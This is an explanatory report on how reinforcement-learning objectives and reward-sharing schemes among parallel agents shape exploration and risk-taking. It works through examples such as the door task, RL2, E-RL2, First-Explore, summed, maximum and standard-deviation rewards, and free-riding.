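# Exploration risk in reinforcement learning: how sharing rewards among parallel agents changes the risks they take

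## Exploration, risk and parallel agents: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the results of its own actions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated or real robot, and the environment returns a number, called the reward, that scores what happened. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to try actions, some of them bad, and shift towards those that scored well. The agent may lose reward while it finds out what works, and outside a simulator it may also break things.

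Developers usually train on many trials at once, running many agents, or many copies of one agent, in parallel. They must then decide how to turn the batch of results into the reward each agent learns from. That decision affects which trials the agents run later.

### How an agent learns from its returns

The rule by which an agent picks actions is its *policy*. Usually this is a neural network that gives each available action a probability. A *rollout* is one run of the policy through a task, and the *return* is the total reward collected in that rollout. In the standard definition, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, set out for readers from both reinforcement learning and language modelling, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards:

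G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1, the common choice for language models, the return is a plain sum.

The aim is a policy with the highest expected return. Policy-gradient methods pursue it by adjusting the network's parameters after each batch of rollouts. One classic version is REINFORCE, whose odd name, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, abbreviates the three factors in its update. In modern notation the change to the parameters θ is

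Δθ = α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is the step size, b is a baseline, and the last factor is the direction that makes the action a, taken in situation s, more probable. The middle factor, G − b, is the *advantage*: how much better than the baseline the rollout scored. If it is positive, training makes the actions in that rollout more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The baseline is often just the average return of the batch, which means that a rollout with a respectable return still loses ground when the others did better. Whatever rule a designer uses to combine the results of several agents, the rule reaches the policy through this one number.

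Consider an agent that chooses between two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 1. The right lever gives 10 on one pull in five and nothing otherwise, so it averages 2. The policy starts out equally likely to pull either lever, and the first batch has four rollouts of one pull each, two left and two right. In this example both right pulls give nothing, which has a 64% chance of happening. The returns are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and subtracting their average of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The policy keeps one adjustable score per lever and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. One correctly computed update with step size 1, averaged over the four rollouts, then raises the probability of pulling the left lever from 50% to about 62%, even though the right lever is better on average.

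### What happens when exploration stops

The next batch will probably contain fewer right pulls, giving the policy fewer chances to get the 10. After a few more unlucky rounds, it may pull right so seldom that it stays with the left lever for good, earning half the available reward. Pulling the lever that looks best so far is called *exploitation*, and pulling another to learn about it is called *exploration*. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) describe the trade-off in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*: an agent that has visited only a small part of its environment makes poor decisions, while one that keeps seeking out unfamiliar parts misses reward it could have had.

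The policy gradient tends to make the first problem worse. Training reinforces the choices that were rewarded, so the model's probability concentrates on them and it samples fewer alternatives that might have been rewarded more. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents this for a language model trained as a search agent, using entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. In the single run logged, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps and the agent stopped exploring. High entropy does not solve the problem either, since a model that spreads its probability too widely produces incoherent text.

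Agents that stop exploring early can behave unsafely as well as miss rewards. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, built a small navigation task with a goal region and a trap. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. Agents that gathered their data by acting in the environment tended to find the goal at once, stop exploring, and learn nothing about the trap. In the test, agents started in the upper right corner, near the trap, and those trained with the comparison methods crashed in roughly 70 to 90% of attempts.

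### Why rollouts run in parallel

Researchers run agents in parallel to collect data faster. N identical agents in N copies of a simulator collect data N times as fast, according to *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues, 2025). *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that simulators running on graphics processors now handle tens of thousands of environments on a single device. The returns diminish, however, because running one policy that many times produces many similar trajectories.

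De Paola and colleagues measure a group's coverage of a task by the entropy of all the states its members visit. This entropy equals the average entropy of the individual agents plus a term for how far each agent's visits differ from those of the group as a whole. For identical agents the second term is zero, and parallelism mainly saves time. If m agents visit entirely separate regions, the term is log m, so a group of eight such agents covers, in effect, eight times as many states as its average member.

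Three ways of running agents in parallel recur in this research. In the most common one, copies of one policy each run in a separate copy of the task. The runs differ only by chance, and all their results go into a single update of one network.

In *Concurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Chinnaobireddy and colleagues, 2019), the agents communicate while they act. These "rollout" agents start from the same state in the same task and pass information to one another, so they can explore different regions. In one of the paper's two designs, the agents share network weights but can still behave differently because each begins with its own learned memory state. Part of the motivation was that a learner that merges several streams of experience can use several robot arms at once, rather than one at a time as it would if it ran its episodes in sequence.

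With language models, the parallel rollouts are several answers to the same prompt. Yang and colleagues treat the model as the policy, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, and one complete answer as an episode. The reward usually comes only at the end, for instance from a check on whether the final answer is correct. Each new token is added to the text so far, so the environment introduces no randomness, and all the variety among answers comes from the model's sampling.

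Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, uses this arrangement. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe how it samples several answers per prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline, whereas earlier methods trained a second network to estimate one. If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. The advantages are then +0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each of the others, before GRPO rescales them by the spread of the group's rewards. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. The answers therefore already influence one another's training, although each receives only its own reward. A designer can also change the rewards themselves, for example by giving every answer the sum of the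 group's rewards or the highest reward in the group.

### Training an agent to explore

Parisotto and colleagues use *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one within a few episodes. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot chef. Every kitchen has a different layout. A robot that learned each one from scratch would be slow, and it could be dangerous because its early behaviour is random. By practising in many kitchens, the robot can learn how to find its way around a new one. Parisotto and colleagues divide the agent's time on each new task into *explore episodes*, which are trial runs for gathering information, and a later *exploit episode*, in which the agent uses that information and its performance counts.

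The designer chooses whether the rewards of the explore episodes also count. Beck and colleagues represent this choice as a number K, the index of the first episode whose return enters the training objective. K = 0 means that the agent gets no free exploration. Suppose the agent gets a return of −1 in each of three explore episodes, and what it learns lets it get +2 in the exploit episode. If every episode counts, the total is −1 and the agent would have done better to stay idle. If only the exploit episode counts, the total is +2. Beck and colleagues write that a free exploration period "enables more risk-taking", but training effort is wasted when the risks go wrong.

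### Reward loss and harm

"Risk" in that last sentence means the chance of a poor return, but other papers use it to mean the chance of damage. This report uses *reward loss* for a low or negative training reward and *harm* for damage outside the reward signal, such as a broken robot or a misused computer.

On a real robot, a bad return and physical damage can coincide. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) contrasts an Atari game, where a badly chosen action may lower the agent's score, with a robot helicopter, which may fly into the ground or damage property. If the designer has put a penalty on crashing, each crash of the real helicopter both lowers the return and wrecks the machine. In a simulator, the same crash brings the same penalty but damages nothing, and the next rollout begins from a fresh copy. De Paola and colleagues give this as one reason to train a robotic arm in simulation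 first. However, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* states that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures every complex situation.

Harm can also occur without any loss of reward. A robot rewarded only for clearing a table quickly can chip the plates and still collect its full reward. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate cost signal alongside the reward and limits the cost, so that a high reward cannot make up for too much damage. With language models, the risk of harm depends on the task. A wrong answer to a mathematics exercise loses reward but hurts nobody, while a model that runs commands on a live machine during training is closer to the helicopter, because its mistakes can cause damage.

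*Safe exploration* means learning by trial while keeping harm during learning within a limit. The words "during learning" carry most of the difficulty. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) uses the example of a robot arm that should not collide with itself or with nearby objects, and requires this from the initial learning period onwards, when the agent cannot yet predict what its actions will do. Wendl and colleagues write the condition as

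J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every episode n = 1, …, N

where J_c(π_n) is the expected cost of the policy in use in training episode n, and d is the safety budget. They put no such condition on performance. Poor returns on the way to a good policy are tolerable, and excess cost is not.

Another measure, which *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) credits to Achiam and Amodei, is the average cost over all of training. It is much more lenient than the per-episode rule. With a limit of 1, a training run of ninety-nine harmless episodes and one with an expected cost of 50 averages 0.5 and passes, even though that one episode has fifty times the cost the per-episode rule allows. The paper argues that such measures can miss how severe the unsafe actions were, and proposes also counting the longest series of consecutive unsafe steps.

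An agent that learns only by trial and error has to encounter a danger to learn about it. Leike and Reddy's examples of unsafe states include a robot driven into a ditch and an embarrassing email sent to one's boss. They point out that even human feedback often comes too late, because the usual methods ask people to judge what the agent has already done. Many common exploration rules also ignore danger, choosing actions at random or favouring whatever the agent has not tried. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* adds that a more sophisticated agent, which follows a single exploratory plan for a long time, could do more damage than random actions would if the plan is bad.

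A training scheme that tolerates reward loss is therefore not necessarily safe. Cancelling the penalty for a failed trial removes the pressure to avoid that trial. This may be exactly what the designer wants in a simulator, but on hardware the same penalty of −1 may represent a broken arm, which stays broken whether or not the training rule counts the penalty. Schemes that make agents avoid every trial that could lose reward do not guarantee safety either, as shown by the navigation agents that never learned where the trap was. The question is which risks agents learn to take under each way of combining rewards.

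## Agents that explore one trial at a time: RL2, E-RL2 and First-Explore

An agent that gets several attempts at one task has to weigh the reward it loses in a failed attempt against what it can learn from that attempt. Parisotto and colleagues devised a very small task to show how an agent can get this trade-off wrong. In each episode, the agent makes a single choice, either opening one of a row of closed doors or doing nothing. One door gives a reward of +0.1, every other door gives −1, and doing nothing gives 0. The good door stays in place for a series of episodes and then moves at random, so the agent has to learn how to search for it rather than memorise its position.

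### Three doors and four episodes

Take three doors and four episodes, and suppose the agent opens doors until it finds the good one, then keeps opening that one.

| Good door found on | Rewards in the four episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| first try | +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | +0.4 |
| second try | −1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | −0.7 |
| third try | −1, −1, +0.1, +0.1 | −1.8 |

The three cases are equally likely, so the search earns −0.7 on average. Giving up after one bad door is slightly better, at about −0.53, but doing nothing beats both, so the agent is right never to open a door if every episode counts.

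More episodes would change this answer, but more training would not. The search hits one bad door on average, so its expected reward over n episodes is 0.1 × (n − 1) − 1, which is zero at n = 11 and positive from n = 12. With ten doors, the search hits 4.5 bad ones on average, and its expected reward is positive only from n = 50.

### RL2: every episode counts

RL2 fails because of this arithmetic. Duan, Schulman and colleagues introduced the method in *RL²* (2016). An RL2 agent is a neural network with a memory. At each step it receives the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag for whether the episode has ended. The memory carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when the task changes. Training adjusts the network's weights slowly, over many tasks. Within a new task the weights stay fixed, and the agent holds what it learns about the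 task in memory. The objective is the total reward over the whole series of episodes.

RL2 agents explore when doing so increases their total reward. Duan and colleagues trained them on bandit problems, in which the agent chooses among levers that each give a reward of 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. With ten levers and 100 pulls, RL2 earned an average total reward of 83.5, compared with 49.9 for random pulling and 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index, a rule designed for such problems. In these problems, a bad pull loses only the reward that a better lever might have given.

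With fifty levers and 500 pulls, RL2 fell behind the Gittins rule, scoring 438.9 against 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to copy the Gittins rule, and it performed as well as the rule. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

Parisotto and colleagues ran RL2 on ten doors, with ten explore episodes and one exploit episode. By the arithmetic above, a full search would lose 3.85 on average. RL2 quickly learned to do nothing, opening no doors while exploring and never succeeding in the exploit episode. Parisotto and colleagues attribute this to the worst case, in which the agent loses more than it can win back. The objective averages over all cases, not just the worst one, but here the average is also negative.

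### E-RL2: the explore episodes stop counting

Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, changed the objective. Their method, E-RL2, divides the series into explore and exploit episodes. While the agent acts, its network receives the rewards of both kinds, so it can remember that a certain door cost 1. When the weights are updated, E-RL2 replaces every reward from an explore episode with zero. The return from step i onwards is

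R(xᵢ) = Σ γʲ · rⱼ · χ(xⱼ), summed over steps j = i, …, T

where rⱼ is the reward at step j, γ is the discount factor, and χ is 0 in explore episodes and 1 in exploit episodes.

With three doors, three explore episodes and one exploit episode, an agent that searches always knows the good door by the exploit episode and earns +0.1, while an agent that does nothing earns 0. Searching is now the better policy. The agent still opens one bad door per series on average, but the update leaves out those losses.

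Stadie and colleagues tested the method in Krazy World, a grid in which the colours of the squares and the effects of the controls change from task to task. Goal squares give a reward of +1, death squares end the episode, and other squares block the agent, teleport it or make it slide. In each unfamiliar world, the agents had three explore episodes, and the researchers scored the next two. E-RL2 had the best final score of the four methods compared, but also the most variable results early in training. RL2 did poorly. In its runs, the researchers saw the agent find one goal square and then stop exploring. A world could hold several goals, so stopping was probably a bad policy even by RL2's own objective, unlike in the doors example.

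Stadie and colleagues also counted deaths. In their view, an efficient agent steps on a death square exactly once, to identify it, and avoids that kind afterwards. In a grid world, the agent loses only the rest of an episode to that one death.

E-RL2 makes the training signal sparser. In the ten-door task, the agent makes ten exploratory choices and is trained only on the reward from the exploit episode that follows. Even if that reward is high, there is no way to tell from it which of the ten choices helped. Parisotto and colleagues found that E-RL2 succeeded in 59.5% of series, while parallel agents with other reward-sharing schemes solved the task almost perfectly.

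E-RL2's difficulty was in the search, which barely improved on chance. It opened about 6 different doors per series early in training and 6.42 at the end, while an agent choosing at random among the eleven possible actions (opening one of the ten doors or doing nothing) would open about 6.1. Opening 6.42 of the ten doors finds the good one about 64% of the time, so E-RL2 made fairly good use in the exploit episode of what it had found.

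### When exploring pays and training still gets stuck

In the door task, RL2 finds the best policy for its objective, so the problem lies in the objective. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023, revised 2024) describes a different failure, in tasks where exploring is the best policy but RL2 does not learn it.

In one of their tasks, the dark treasure room, the agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid and observes only its own coordinates. Eight objects are hidden on the grid, each with a value drawn uniformly from −4 to 2. The agent collects an object's value by stepping on it, at most once per episode, and the objects stay in place for ten episodes.

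A newly found object gives a reward of −1 on average. One object in three has a positive value, averaging +1, so each later episode in which the agent returns to the good objects and avoids the bad ones adds an average of 1/3 per object found. Exploring in the first episode therefore raises the total reward, because each object found then adds an average of −1 + 9 × 1/3 = +2 over that episode and the nine that follow.

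That sum assumes the agent always returns to a good object. If it returns only a fraction q of the time, the object is worth −1 + 3q, which is negative when q is below one third. At the start of training the network is random, so q is close to zero and exploring lowers the total return. The updates therefore make exploration rarer. The agent then finds few good objects, so it gets little practice in returning to them, and q stays low. Norman and Clune report that RL2 agents in this task ended up rarely moving.

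Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) had already described a related trap, which they call a chicken-and-egg problem, in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. A robot chef has a reason to look for ingredients only if it can cook with them, but it can learn to cook only after finding them. This trap can arise even when exploring carries no penalty. If the agent explores well but then makes poor use of what it found, the return is low and training discourages the good exploration. E-RL2 can also fall into this trap, and the paper's own method, DREAM, outperformed E-RL2 and other baselines.

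DREAM gives the exploit policy a code identifying each training task, so that it can learn to do the task before the explore policy has learned to search. DREAM then trains the explore policy to recover the information that the exploit policy drew from the code. Norman and Clune object that an agent that depends on such codes cannot handle tasks that are new to it during training, and so cannot progress from easy tasks to hard ones.

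### First-Explore: two policies with different criteria

Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, also trains two policies, which share one network except for its last layer. The explore policy plays a sequence of episodes in a new environment. After each one, the exploit policy reads the record of all the explore policy's episodes so far and plays one episode, which is not added to the record.

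Training then selects episodes to imitate:

- It keeps an exploit episode if its return equals or exceeds the best exploit return so far in that environment.
- It keeps an explore episode if the exploit episode right after it beats the best exploit return so far.

New versions of both policies learn to reproduce the actions in the selected episodes and replace the old versions from time to time. Selection doesn't depend on the explore policy's own return, so an explore episode that loses 4 but reveals a valuable object is selected, and one that loses nothing but reveals nothing is not.

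After training, the designer tries different numbers of explore episodes, k, and keeps the one that gives the highest total reward when the exploit policy plays the remaining episodes. First-Explore therefore has the same goal as RL2, the highest total reward over the whole series, whereas E-RL2 maximizes only the reward from the exploit episodes.

Norman and Clune compared the methods in three domains, training each method five times:

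- **Bandits.** There are ten levers and 100 pulls. The first lever always pays 0.5. The average payoffs of the other nine vary around 0, but the best of the nine averages about 1.5, so it is worth finding.
- **Treasure rooms**, as described above.
- **Ray mazes.** The agent steers through a maze using 15 distance readings. It can see three goals but cannot tell which are traps. Each goal has a 30% chance of paying +1 and otherwise costs 1, and the agent can reach one goal per episode.

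Two of the domains also have a version in which agents can explore without giving up reward early on. In one, the first lever yields 0, and in the other, the objects' values range from 0 to 2. Norman and Clune call the original versions deceptive.

| Domain | Version | First-Explore, mean total | RL2, mean total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | deceptive | 127.7 | 56.1 |
| Bandits | non-deceptive | 128.4 | 117.9 |
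| Treasure rooms | deceptive | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Treasure rooms | non-deceptive | 11.1 | 7.2 |
| Ray mazes | deceptive | 0.47 | 0 |

In the deceptive bandit, four of the five RL2 runs learned to pull only the first lever and collected a total reward of exactly 50. RL2 scored half as much in this version as in the other, even though more reward is available because the first lever gives 0.5 instead of nothing. In the ray mazes, all five RL2 runs learned to turn on the spot and never reached a goal. Perfect play would score at most 0.64 there.

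First-Explore also uses a different network and learning rule from RL2, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of separate policies. First-Explore beats RL2 in the non-deceptive versions too, which suggests that part of its advantage comes from something other than separate policies. RL2's drop between the non-deceptive and deceptive versions is better evidence for the mechanism, since little changes except the reward lost by exploring. Longer training does not seem to solve the problem. Norman and Clune gave HyperX, a related method with a temporary bonus for visiting new places, ten times the usual training in the treasure rooms, and its reward still ended near zero.

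First-Explore also has a weakness, because it rewards an explore episode for improving the next exploit episode but not for making later exploration easier. Norman and Clune illustrate this with someone who has four days to explore a plain, starting from the centre each morning. Walking outwards in a spiral covers as much ground on the first day as walking through one quarter of the plain, but it forces the explorer to cross that ground again on the following days.

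### Telling the two failures apart

The agent stays put in both the door task and the treasure room, but for different reasons. With three doors and four episodes, searching loses 0.7 even if the agent plays perfectly afterwards, so a better training method would still produce an agent that does nothing. Only a different objective, such as E-RL2's, makes opening doors worthwhile. In the treasure room, the objective already rewards exploring, so the training method only needs to get the agent past its early, clumsy phase.

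A longer series can make searching the better policy, but an agent may still fail to learn it. With three doors and twelve episodes, searching earns +0.1 on average if the agent nearly always returns to the good door after finding it. If it does nothing in more than one in ten of those later episodes, searching loses reward again. An RL2 agent early in training would be far less reliable than that, so it would probably learn to leave the doors shut.

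Rentschler and Roberts found in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) that plain reward maximisation can also produce exploration. They fine-tuned a small language model on three-lever bandits, with no bonus for exploring. When each bandit lasted 30 episodes on average, the agent closed about 70% of the gap between random and perfect play, compared with 61% for Thompson sampling, a standard exploration rule. When the bandit changed after every episode, or when the agent's memory was very short, the agent did little better than random play.

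These results are compatible with the failures above because the set-up avoids both causes. No action earned a negative reward, either in the bandits or in the grid world that Rentschler and Roberts also used. The training data came from randomly chosen actions, so an agent that stopped exploring would still have exploratory data to learn from.

### A policy that ignores losses also ignores penalties

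Norman and Clune warn that First-Explore could be unsafe in some environments. The explore policy does not avoid negative rewards, so a penalty for an unsafe action has little effect on it. For example, a chef robot exploring a new recipe in a real home might make mistakes that endanger people or damage the kitchen. Norman and Clune consider simulated environments safe in this respect. For other environments, they propose adding a separate safety penalty to the explore policy's training.

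The warning also applies to E-RL2. In explore episodes, its formula multiplies all penalties by zero, both for choosing a wrong door, which only loses reward, and for starting a fire, which causes harm. Exploit episodes still count, so the trained agent may be careful in those, but by then the harm from the explore episodes has already happened.

RL2's objective counts penalties but lets later rewards offset them. With three doors and twelve episodes, it favours opening doors that may give a reward of −1, because later prizes outweigh the penalty. If that −1 stood for a broken robot arm, the objective would favour risking the arm for a handful of small rewards.

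### The same choices with language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same ideas to language model agents and have again disagreed about which episodes should count.

LaMer, the method in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), is close to RL2. It gives the model up to three attempts at a task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which becomes part of its input for the next attempt. The training objective adds up the returns of all attempts but multiplies each later one by a further factor, normally 0.6, so a success on the third attempt is worth 0.36 of a success on the first. A larger factor encourages exploration because a late success loses less of its value.

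In the puzzle game MineSweeper, LaMer solved 44.1% of boards on the first attempt and 74.4% within three. GiGPO, the strongest conventional training method in the comparison, solved 52.0% and 55.1%. The pattern was the same in a simulated shopping task, where LaMer rose from 67.8% to 89.1% and GiGPO from 73.4% to 75.2%. The LaMer agents gave up some early success for information. An RL2-style objective can produce that trade when the reward for a later success is large enough to outweigh the early failure, which was not the case in the door task.

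*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead aims at the last episode's score, which is closer to E-RL2. It rewards each episode for its improvement over the previous one. If three episodes score −10, −10 and +10, the rewards are −10, 0 and +20. These sum to +10, the score of the last episode alone, so the early failures cancel out. In the experiments they cancel only partly, because MAGE also applies a discount factor of 0.6 to later episodes. Leaving aside the discount within episodes, two fifths of the first episode's score remains in its training signal.

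MAGE reached 100% on the shopping task by its final episode. When its developers used a LaMer-style sum of rewards instead, the agent hardly improved from one episode to the next. This is weak evidence against summing, because Jiang and colleagues had measured a gain of 21 percentage points on the same task with such a sum and the same base model.

A third approach rewards exploration directly. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) observed that models trained only to complete tasks explore narrowly, stop early and keep returning to familiar places. They therefore alternate ordinary training rollouts, in which the model is rewarded for completing a task, with rollouts that have no task. In these, the model is rewarded for the share of checkpoints it discovers from a prepared list of things such as rooms, objects and usable tools, so finding 12 of 20 earns 0.6. At test time,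 the model explores for a fixed number of steps and summarises what it has found before receiving its task.

The coverage reward gives the explore episodes their own frequent signal, which E-RL2 lacks, and a poor exploit policy no longer lowers the reward for a good search. But someone has to write the checkpoints, and the model gets the same reward for finding a useless object as for finding one the task requires. The reward also doesn't penalize damage, so a checkpoint reached by breaking something would count in full, although nothing can break in the text-based simulations that Ye and colleagues used.

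Methods that learn across a series of attempts are slow to train because each attempt depends on the record of the earlier ones, so the attempts in a series must run one after another. When Jiang and colleagues gave LaMer and conventional training the same number of rollouts per update, LaMer took about twice as long.

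## Five ways to share reward among parallel agents

In Concurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning, the method of Parisotto and colleagues, agents play the explore episodes in parallel. A policy with its own weights then receives what they found and plays one exploit episode. In the ten-door task, this shortens the chain of choices from eleven (ten to explore and one to exploit) to two, so the reward from the exploit episode has to be traced back through far fewer choices.

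The agents communicate through LSTMs, a kind of neural network with a memory. For the door task, Parisotto and colleagues used one LSTM that takes in all ten agents' observations and outputs an action for each. For two harder tasks, they gave each agent its own LSTM and added a central LSTM that reads all the agents' memories at every step and sends them a summary at the next.

An episode of the door task lasts one step, so the ten agents choose at the same time, before any of them has anything to report. They cannot agree during the episode on who opens which door, so training has to assign the doors in advance, for instance by making agent 4 always open door 4. Communication matters only after the agents have chosen, when the exploit policy needs the prize's location.

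Agents can also pool their results without pooling their rewards. A year earlier, Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, in *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a team of agents a shared store of observations. Each agent adds its own random noise to the stored rewards before learning from them, and keeps the same noise throughout, so the agents learn different things from the same data and explore in different directions. *DPEPO* (2026) applied the parallel set-up to language models. One model acts in several copies of a task that start from the same state, and at each step it picks which copies to act in.

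### The five schemes

Suppose that K agents explore and that agent i collects the return Gᵢ. A reward-sharing scheme turns all K returns into the reward that trains agent i. Parisotto and colleagues define five:

| Scheme | Reward for agent i while exploring | Original name |
|---|---|---|
| own | Gᵢ | Separate Rewards |
| sum | G₁ + … + G_K | Shared Reward |
| zero | 0 | Zero-Until-Exploit |
| maximum | max(G₁, …, G_K) | Max-Until-Exploit |
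| standard deviation | √( Σ (Gⱼ − Ḡ)² / K ), where Ḡ is the average return | StDev-Until-Exploit |

The own-reward scheme applies RL2's objective to parallel agents, and the zero scheme applies E-RL2's. Summing rewards is common when agents have to cooperate. The own-reward and summed schemes use the same rule in explore and exploit episodes. The zero, maximum and standard deviation schemes use a special rule only in explore episodes, and the exploit policy learns from the reward it earns.

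Parisotto and colleagues meant the maximum as a compromise. Unlike the zero scheme, it keeps a training signal in the explore episodes, but only one agent has to do well, so the others can take risks. The standard deviation is high when the agents' returns differ widely. Parisotto and colleagues concede that rewarding this spread does not match the goal of every task, but they found it useful where exploring is very risky.

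### Three agents and three doors

An example with three agents and three doors shows how the schemes differ. If each agent opens a different door, the returns are −1, −1 and +0.1. If all three open the same door, they all get +0.1 one time in three and −1 otherwise. If no agent opens a door, they all get 0. The table gives the average reward under each scheme, leaving out the exploit episode.

| Scheme | Three different doors | All the same door | No door |
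|---|---|---|---|
| own (average per agent) | −0.63 | −0.63 | 0 |
| sum | −1.9 | −1.9 | 0 |
| zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| maximum | +0.1 | −0.63 | 0 |
| standard deviation | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |

Under own and summed rewards, doing nothing is best. These schemes also give the same average reward whether the agents spread out or copy one another, although spreading out always finds the good door and copying finds it only one time in three. Under the zero scheme, the choice depends entirely on feedback from the exploit episode. Only the maximum and the standard deviation directly reward the agents for spreading out. Under the maximum, copying is worse than doing nothing because agents that copy one another can all lose at once, making even the best return −1.

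In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) prove a related result for teams that divide their effort among several tasks. Suppose four agents each have one unit of effort to divide among four tasks, and the team's reward is the average score over the tasks. If a task's score is the highest effort that any agent puts into it, four agents that each specialize in a different task earn a reward of 1, while four agents that all divide their effort in the same way earn 0.25. If the score is instead the agents' average effort on the task, both teams earn 0.25.

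In general, a team of different agents can have an advantage if the task score rises when their efforts become more unequal, as the maximum does, but not if it rises when their efforts even out, as the minimum does. When Amir and colleagues trained agents on these games, the advantage of specialising matched the predicted values. Their agents knew what each task was worth, unlike agents facing closed doors, but the contrast between averaging and taking the maximum is the same.

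### What happens to large losses

The next version changes the loss behind a bad door from −1 to −100. Parisotto and colleagues did not run it, so what follows is a deduction from their definitions.

If three agents open three different doors, the returns are −100, −100 and +0.1. The sum falls to −199.9. The maximum is still +0.1, so under that scheme the reward stays the same even though the losses are a hundred times larger. The standard deviation rises from 0.52 to about 47, so using it as the reward gives the agents more for larger losses.

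The agents can collect this reward without learning anything. Suppose they already know that a door is bad. If one agent opens it again while the other two do nothing, the returns are −100, 0 and 0, and the standard deviation is still about 47.

The maximum reflects losses only when every agent loses at once. This cannot happen if one agent does nothing, because the best return is then at least 0. A designer might add a large penalty to prevent harm, but under the maximum it would not affect the explore policies as long as one agent avoided it. If the −100 represents a wrecked robot, the wreck does not lower the reward under the maximum, and it raises the reward under the standard deviation.

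### When summed rewards justify a search

Summing counts every agent's losses, but it does not always lead to inaction. With three doors, two agents that open different doors always learn which door is good, because if both of theirs are bad, the third must be good. Each opening returns about −0.63 on average, so together they lose about 1.27. Each later use of the good door returns 0.1, so the gains outweigh the average loss from the 13th use onwards. Under summed rewards, it doesn't matter which agents make those later uses.

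With ten doors, nine agents have to open one door each. Each opening returns −0.89 on average, for a total loss of 8.01, so the search yields a net gain from the 81st use. An agent searching alone came out ahead in a series of only 50 episodes, because it stops as soon as it finds the good door. It opens 4.5 bad doors on average, while nine agents choosing at once open 8.1. Parallel agents save time, but they cannot cancel their trials when one of them finds the good door. If bad doors did real damage, the parallel search would do nearly twice as much.

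### Free-riding

When each agent receives only its own reward, agents can fail to search even when every agent would gain from searching. In one example, two agents face three doors. In the explore episode, each agent either opens a door or does nothing, and if both open doors, they choose different ones. Both agents then learn the results, and each plays eight exploit episodes, opening a door only if it knows the door is good. The table shows one agent's average earnings.

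| | The other agent opens a door | The other agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opens a door | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.27 | 0 |

If both agents open a door, each loses 0.63 on average, but they always identify the good door and each then earns 0.8. If only one does, the pair finds the good door one time in three. An agent earns more by doing nothing, whatever the other agent does. Two agents that each learn to maximise their own return will therefore tend to end up with 0, although each would average +0.17 if both opened a door. Summing the rewards removes this conflict. The pair's total is +0.33 if both open a door, −0.1 if one does and 0 if neither does, so the best policy is for both to open one.

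This is the standard problem of *free-riding*: all the agents share the information, but only the agent that gathers it bears any losses from doing so. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analysed it in a model that economists have used widely since. Each player repeatedly chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky option of unknown quality, which is either good for all players or bad for all players. A good option pays a lump sum at random moments and a bad one never pays, so the first payment proves that the option is good. All players see one another's results. In one of the paper's examples, several companies can explore a new oil field. Each company pays for its own drilling, but the first to strike oil shows the others where to drill.

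As long as nobody has a success, the players become more pessimistic. The model gives the probability p* at which they should give up. For N players who maximise their joint payoff, it is

p* = rs / ((r + Nλ)(g − s) + rs)

where s is the safe payoff per unit of time, g the average payoff of a good risky option, λ the rate at which a good option produces successes, and r the rate at which the players discount the future. A larger N lowers p*. A larger group should persist for longer, because more players benefit from a success.

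Players who each look after their own payoff do not persist longer than a single player would. Keller and colleagues look for equilibria, sets of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In the equilibrium where all players behave alike, they give up at the single-player cut-off, however many players there are. Near the lower cut-off for the group, a player who makes one more trial gains only 1/N of the payoff it gives up, and the other players receive the rest of the benefit. In other equilibria, the players take turns trying the risky option. These waste less time, but if the players change roles only a limited number of times, they still stop at the single-player cut-off.

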